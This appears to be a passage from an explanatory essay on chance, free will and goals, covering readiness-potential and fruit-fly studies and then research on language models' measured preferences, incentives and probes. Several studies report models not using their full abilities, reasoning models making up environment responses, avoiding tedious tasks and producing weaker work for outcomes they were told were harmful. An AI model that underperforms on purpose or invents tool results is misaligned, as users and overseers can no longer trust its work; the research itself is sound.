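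Forming a picture of the world and using it to compare actions both require copying information. To decide whether to walk to work or take the bus, you need to take in information about the weather, then use the same picture of the world twice, once with you walking and once with you on the bus. But by the no-cloning theorem, no process can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Suppose a machine correctly copies a particle in state 0 and a particle in state 1. If we give it a particle in an equal combination of the two, quantum mechanics implies that it will produce a linked pair. Measuring the pair will give 00 half the time and 11 half the time. Two true copies would be independent, so 00, 01, 10 and 11 would each turn up a quarter of the time.

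Even if the agent got as many identical copies as it wanted from the world, it would fail at the third task. A quantum process that picks the right action when one simulation clearly succeeds and the other clearly fails will generally carry out a mixture of the two actions in intermediate cases. Approximate copying helps a little, but Adlam and colleagues find that it isn't accurate or general enough for reliable agency.

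An agent's brain could still involve quantum chance. Large objects in regular contact with their surroundings behave classically enough for copying to work, and Adlam and colleagues allow an agent's choices to be partly random. Kane's businesswoman could therefore be a mostly classical agent with some quantum noise in her neurons. But the parts of her that compare stopping with walking on would have to be classical, and a quantum theory of free will would have to explain what the quantum noise adds.

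### Noise and the moment of moving

Brain research gives some idea of the role chance might play in voluntary action. About two seconds before people make a voluntary movement, electrodes on the scalp begin to pick up a slow build-up of brain activity called the readiness potential. In 1983 Benjamin Libet and colleagues reported that this build-up begins before people are aware of intending to move. Libet concluded that the brain had already started the action by then, and many others have taken this as evidence against free will.

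Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement*, offer a different explanation. In their task, people had to make a movement at some point in the next several seconds, with nothing to tell them when. The model contains a level of activity that changes like this:

change in level = input − leak × level + random noise

The input represents a weak urge to move, and the person moves when the level reaches a threshold. Suppose the input is 0.1 per second and the level loses half its value per second. Without noise, the level would settle at 0.2, so if the threshold is 0.3, the person would never move. Noise makes the level fluctuate around 0.2, and the person moves when it reaches 0.3.

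The slow build-up then comes largely from how researchers average their recordings. They line up many trials by the moment of movement, which selects the stretches in which the level happened to be rising. If you toss a coin until you get four heads in a row, repeat this hundreds of times, and line up the sequences by their endings, the last four tosses will all be heads, even though no process began four tosses from the end to produce them.

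Schurger and colleagues also predicted that, if the level wanders all the time, people should respond faster to an unexpected signal that arrives when the level is already high. To test this, they ran a second experiment in which sounds interrupted people at unpredictable times, and people had to press the button as quickly as they could. As predicted, the fast responses followed a slow build-up that started well before the sound. The build-up could not have been preparation to respond to the sound, because people didn't know it was coming.

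If the model is right, the early part of the readiness potential doesn't show that the brain has already decided to move. According to *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement*, Schurger and colleagues put the decision about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people report becoming aware of it. But *Probing for intentions* notes that researchers still disagree about what the readiness potential reflects.

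The experiment removes one argument against volition but doesn't provide one for it. People had already agreed to move, and the noise only set the timing. They had no reason to prefer one second to the next, so leaving the timing to chance did not reduce their control. We can learn little from the result about a choice like Anna's, in which the reasons differ and the outcome matters. It also doesn't show that anything in the brain is undetermined. The noise in the model stands for whatever fluctuations the brain has, and these might have definite causes, like the mouse's hidden digits.

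### Flies with nothing to look at

In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) asked why an animal's behavior varies when nothing around it changes. They glued fruit flies to a hook, so that they could beat their wings but not turn, and surrounded them with an evenly lit white screen. An instrument measured how hard each fly tried to turn left or right. According to Science News' *Fly Moves*, the 13 flies kept changing the direction they tried to turn, although they had nothing to react to.

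Simple noise might have produced turns that followed a Poisson process, like the clicks of a Geiger counter, in which an event is equally likely at every moment however long ago the last one was. The intervals between the flies' turns departed from this pattern much more than computer-generated random intervals did. Clusters of quick turns alternated with long gaps, as they do when some animals search for food. The researchers also forecast each fly's turns from its earlier ones more accurately when they used more strongly nonlinear models, in which small differences can have large effects. They concluded that the fly's brain generates the pattern itself, through unstable circuits.

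These results are evidence against treating all of the variation as errors in the fly's response to its surroundings, but they don't rule out chance. Maye and colleagues found a similar pattern of intervals in a Cox process, a Poisson process whose rate varies at random. Unstable circuits could also amplify tiny random events, or they could be fully deterministic but very hard to predict.

The fly produces its own turns, unlike a mouse whose wrong turns are caused by an experimenter's implant, but this doesn't show that the fly chooses them. The weather also produces its own complicated changes without choosing them. To find out whether the fly controls its turning, we would have to reward it for turning differently, such as by relieving it from heat whenever it turned left, and see whether it changed its pattern of turns to get more relief.

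## Goals in language models that sample their outputs

Researchers can study a language model more closely than they can a fly or a mouse, because they can often read its choice probabilities directly instead of estimating them from behaviour, and they can record all its internal activity while it chooses. Language models have therefore become the main systems on which researchers test the rival views of goals against data.

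### How a model picks a word

Given the text so far, a language model's network calculates a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. A further step turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = exp(logit / τ) / Σ exp(logit / τ)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, which the user or developer sets. The program then randomly draws one token and adds it to the text, and the network calculates scores for the next one.

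This is the softmax rule, with logits in place of expected utilities and 1/τ in place of β. Suppose a model must answer "A" or "B", and at a temperature of 1 it answers "A" 80% of the time. Doubling the temperature lowers this to 67%, as it did for the particle in its two wells. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability that the model answers "A" approaches 100%.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out that a sampling model fits random utility theory exactly. Economists usually have to estimate a person's utilities from choices, but anyone with access to the network can read a model's utilities directly, as logits. These are utilities only in a weak sense, because we can assign such utilities to any random policy, including that of a mouse with a stiff leg. A model with a habit of answering "A" will give "A" a high logit whatever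 option "A" stands for.

Buchanan and Foster therefore tested whether the logits behave like utilities. They offered twelve models menus of investments with different returns and risks. The models reliably turned down investments that had both lower returns and higher risk, and all were risk-averse. But moving an investment to another place on the menu could change its score, and adding a clearly inferior third investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the other two. Neither could happen under softmax if each investment had a fixed utility, so the scores must have depended on the whole menu.

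Many models write out reasoning before they answer, which moves some of the randomness into the reasoning. Suppose a model's reasoning begins with cost 80% of the time and with safety 20% of the time, and that it always answers "A" after cost and "B" after safety. It still answers "A" 80% of the time, but the reasoning now determines the answer. Arghal and colleagues found that after their model had reasoned, the probability of its chosen action was close to 1, so they had to estimate its policy by running it many times.

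### What the goal would belong to

When people say a language model wants something, they could mean the network, the text it produces, the character it portrays, or the whole program that runs it.

In principle, the network always gives the same scores for the same text, so it makes no random choices. Rajcic and Søgaard note that a language model itself only outputs probabilities, and that sampling is an addition. If the goal belongs to the network alone, sampling is an outside influence on its output, like the icy floor that sends a mouse to the wrong side.

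A finished text is a poor candidate for having a goal because it does nothing. But while the model is still writing, its next action depends partly on the text so far. If a random draw puts "cost matters most" into the reasoning, everything after it may follow from that statement. The system could then have a goal that lasts only as long as the text does.

The character a model is told to play can greatly affect its preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had a model choose between outcomes as different American politicians, changing only the politician it was told to be. Its preferences as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its preferences as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its preferences as Donald Trump.

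An agent program runs a model in a loop and carries out the actions the model picks, as Voyager does in Minecraft. The program's goal may be written in its instructions, and it will pursue something else if we rewrite them.

On the predictive view, we can attribute the goal to whichever of these gives the best predictions, which will usually include the instructions and the sampler. On the causal view, we should ask what we would have to change to change the goal. Editing a sentence is enough to change the politicians' goals. Other preferences depend on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Buchanan and Foster, for example, gave an open model chosen levels of risk aversion by training it further.

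### Preferences in repeated choices

Mazeika and colleagues made the best-known attempt to find a language model's preferences. They listed 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them by answering "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders, usually ten times at a temperature of 1. They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which every outcome has an average utility and its own amount of noise.

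To check the fit, they used the utilities to predict choices left out of the fitting. The predictions were more accurate for more capable models. Cycles also became rarer, appearing in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the particular preferences may not hold for current ones.

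On the preference view, to have preferences is to make consistent choices like these. The choices also meet Dennett's test for a real pattern, because the fitted model uses 1,000 numbers to summarise preferences over the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes. The choices are weaker evidence about their causes. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes, simple programs that try to read information from a network's internal activity, and recovered the utilities quite well in larger models. But information that a probe can read may have no effect on the network's answers.

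### Changing the order and the wording

When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. With $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car. They conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A", and they show that averaging over the two orders makes the fitted utilities more accurate.

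A simpler explanation would also fit the evidence. If being labelled "A" added a fixed amount to an option's score, the model would choose "A" whenever the scores were close, and the other option only when its score was much higher. Averaging over the orders would remove this bias and improve the fit in the same way.

Averaging over both orders of a pair of options can make a fixed habit look like chance. A model that always answers "A" picks each option 50% of the time, the same as one that tosses a coin. Comparing its answers before and after swapping the options shows that their order determined its choice, so this check can identify one kind of hidden cause.

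Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it changed little across seven languages, typing errors, different labels, and long stretches of unrelated computer code. Changing the temperature left the average utilities almost the same, with correlations above 0.99. The temperature result is weaker evidence of stability than it sounds. If a model answers with a single token, raising the temperature shrinks every gap between logits by the same factor, so it can't reverse which option the model picks more often.

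Later studies found varying degrees of consistency in models' answers. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B compare 15 countries on various traits. Rewording the questions significantly changed a country's rank in 8.9% of tests, while changing the setting in which the model was supposedly working did so in 35.6%. Most shifts were small, and on subjective traits a country moved about one place on average between settings. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found larger failures in tests of 30 models. When choosing between short-term and long-term options, several families of models often reversed their answer if the options swapped places, especially for periods of one to five years.

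Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, studied nine models' choices of flights, restaurants and products. Each model's favourites settled quickly under repeated sampling and mostly stayed the same when the wording, order or temperature changed, but they differed greatly between models. Mazeika and colleagues had found that models' utilities became more alike as models became more capable, but that trend may not extend to everyday choices like these.

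Buchanan and Foster offer a way to reconcile some of these results. In their tests, a model's ranking of the options was fairly stable, but the strength of its preferences was not. A change in strength reverses a choice only if the two options were already close. If this holds more widely, we can trust a model's clear preferences more than an exact figure such as ten lives for one. However, the review of earlier work in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) treats as an open question whether measured preferences are stable characteristics of models at all.

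### One noisy ranking or several

Fitting a single average utility to each outcome assumes that a model has one ranking and departs from it by chance. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this assumption on seven models. The models compared pairs of items from four sets of 50: jokes, people whom a runaway car might hit, American cities by population, and isotopes by half-life. Every pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings.

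If a model has one ranking and the same kind of noise affects every comparison, then whenever it usually picks x over y and y over z, it should pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this rule far more than sampling error would explain, even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

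Some breaches of the rule don't count against Mazeika and colleagues' view, because they allow some outcomes to be noisier than others. Suppose x is slightly better than y on average but very noisy, while y and z have almost no noise. A model could then choose y over z almost every time but x over z only 75% of the time. A full cycle, like the one with the athlete, is stronger evidence against their view, because no set of average utilities with symmetric noise can produce it.

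Chawla and colleagues propose that the model has several rankings, each consistent, and that each answer follows one of them. They also allow for some answers to be random, because models' answers to hard moral questions sometimes include a statement that the choice is random. To test the proposal, they held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted those answers from the rest. Several rankings usually predicted the answers at least as well as a single one, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and the half-lives.

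The number of rankings varied widely between models. On the car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B needed only one, which protected children and pregnant women, whereas DeepSeek-R1 14B used almost all of the five that the method allowed. Several rankings don't necessarily mean rival values, because some models also needed several for city populations, which are a matter of fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in two of its rankings and forty-first in the main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and they acknowledge that they have no independent evidence for the rankings and can't rule out noise that affects several comparisons together.

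These results count against reading the models' choice probabilities as a fixed preference plus simple error, but they don't establish that a model's preferences literally change from one answer to the next. If a model answers immediately with a single token, the network computes the probabilities before any random draw, so no ranking can have been drawn first. When a model reasons first, however, an early draw could change the course of its reasoning, and the rankings might correspond to real differences between runs.

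### Whether preferred outcomes motivate a model

Someone who wants an outcome will usually work for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether this holds for seven models. They first used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit utilities for outcomes such as saving lives in particular countries or adopting particular policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices.

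The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three other models judged the pieces without knowing which outcome was at stake.

| What the prompt compared | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51% |
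| Strong appeal for effort or no appeal | 77% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 41% |

An appeal for effort improved the models' work enough for the judges to notice, so the models could evidently do better. Yet offering a model an outcome it had ranked high made no detectable difference. Like the tests in which psychologists make a rat's food worthless, the experiment changes what success brings but leaves the task alone. A strict follower of the preference view can reply that the models still had the preferences they revealed, but didn't reveal them in their prose. On the causal view, the result casts much more doubt on whether the models wanted those outcomes, since a state that amounts to wanting an outcome should do more than select "A" or "B". The result isn't decisive, because the models may not have believed in the sponsor, and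 the drop in quality for harmful outcomes suggests that some consequences did affect their work.

Choices with consequences may be better evidence of a model's goals than answers about imaginary outcomes. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain results, and found that preferences inferred from these choices described the models' later actions much better than their stated preferences did.

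### Ability that a model doesn't use

Everitt and colleagues studied goals that the experimenter supplies. They applied their measure of how fully a system uses its abilities to eight language models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model was given a simulated set of three to five blocks, all between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error of about 10%.

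A model that measures repeatedly can choose correctly much more often. Suppose two blocks are 8 and 8.5 centimetres high. A model that picks the taller-looking one will be right about 67% of the time after one reading of each block, and about 90% of the time after nine.

To find out what a model could do, the researchers separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder who made errors of that size and always used the two blocks that looked tallest. If random building gave an average height of 15 centimetres, the simulated builder reached 17 and the model reached 16.5, the model would score 1.5 / 2, or 0.75.

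Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then built a poor tower. GPT-4 and GPT-4o followed building instructions almost perfectly in isolation, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan what to build. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, which suggests the score measures something fairly general about each of them.

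The experiments took place in March and April 2025, and newer models may well behave differently. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before acting, but these often made up the environment's responses.

Someone predicting what a model will do can use the score to judge how far to trust the assumption that it will pursue the goal in its instructions. On the preference view, a model that stops measuring early may prefer to finish quickly. Everitt and colleagues accept that training may have given models other goals, such as keeping their answers short, and that their study measured only devotion to the stated goal. The results don't show what inside the models makes them stop early.

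The method can separate lack of ability from lack of effort. But it averages over 30 runs of each task, so we can't tell whether a model was slightly careless every time or changed its aim on some runs.

### Looking for the goal inside

Arghal and colleagues tested the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that reasons before it acts, and examined its network. The model had to move one square at a time across a map to reach a goal, and it could see the whole map. The maps were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes. The model attempted each of 300 maps ten times, at a temperature of 0.7.

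On open floors, all of the model's moves were optimal, but in full mazes only 67% were. Rotating or reflecting a map made no significant difference, as we would expect if the model was responding to the layout and the goal. However, on maps where a key had no use, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time, which an economist could call a revealed preference for keys. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from games that keys are worth having.

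They then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the network's activity just before it began to reason. The better probe labelled about 70% of the squares correctly and, on average, placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real map would have been right on the reconstructed one. The model may therefore have been making sensible moves based on a mistaken picture of where things were.

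This is the kind of evidence we would need to tell a mistaken belief from a failure to act on a correct one, but it is weaker than it looks from the 58% figure. On an open floor, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so many wrong moves would count as correct even on an unrelated map. Across map sizes, the model's moves also fitted the real map 87% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues suggest that this is because the probe's picture was blurred and they had to pick a single square for the goal.

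After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy at reconstructing the map fell from 75% to 60%, while another probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 42% to 66%. These changes and the near-certainty of the final draw suggest that the reasoning largely settles the move. The choice looks random to an observer who sees only the map and the move because much of what decides it is in the reasoning text.

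On the causal view, a map inside the network matters only if it guides the moves. To test this, the researchers took activity from runs in which they had moved the model or the goal, and copied it into runs on the original map. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either where the model was reading the map or just before it named its move. Replacing all the activity at the map is not very different from showing the model another map. Changing single layers where the probes had found the information had no effect. So the experiment shows that information about the goal is present, but leaves open whether the model uses the information the probes read to choose its moves.

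### Whether the models only play characters

A language model first learns to continue text by many people, and further training makes it speak as a helpful assistant. One could therefore say that the model only plays a character, and that the character's goals are no more the model's own than Macbeth's ambitions are the actor's. The case of the simulated politicians supports this view, and so does the finding that calling a model a "world-class" writer improves its essays even though the stakes stay the same.

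Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, reply that some preferences don't suit the character that training is meant to produce. A perfectly helpful assistant, for example, would have no reason to avoid dull work. The study tested 20 models and made them begin or complete the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model could do a task a certain number of times or twice as many. For the same length of output, models were generally more likely to choose the smaller number if the task was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than if it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models.

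Another experiment drew on what models wrote when they were free to write anything, which was mostly contemplative essays (336 of 400 texts). Almost every model preferred questions designed to produce the kind of text it had written freely over questions that people had really asked. Wang and colleagues call this a preference for leisure, but a model may simply be more likely to choose a question whose answer it was already likely to write.

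People also write a great deal about dull work and quiet reflection, nearly always with the same preferences. A model that imitated people would pick up these preferences too, so they may show only that the character is more human than its makers intended. Wang and colleagues couldn't check where the preferences came from because they had no access to versions of the models from before assistant training.

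A better reply is that comparing the system to an actor assumes it has a second set of goals behind the performance. An actor playing Macbeth wants applause, or wants to get home, and these wishes explain why the performance happens and when it stops. Unless the network has something similar, there are no other goals to contrast with the character's. An agent program also carries out its character's decisions, so if the character decides to delete a file, the program deletes it. On the predictive view, a character has as good a claim to goals as anything else if the system plays it consistently and its choices take effect.

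The causal view requires more, but we can test whether to attribute a preference to the character by changing the character and seeing whether the preference changes too. Political preferences clearly change. If a preference stayed the same in every role, as a bias towards whichever option is labelled "A" might, it would be more natural to attribute it to the network.
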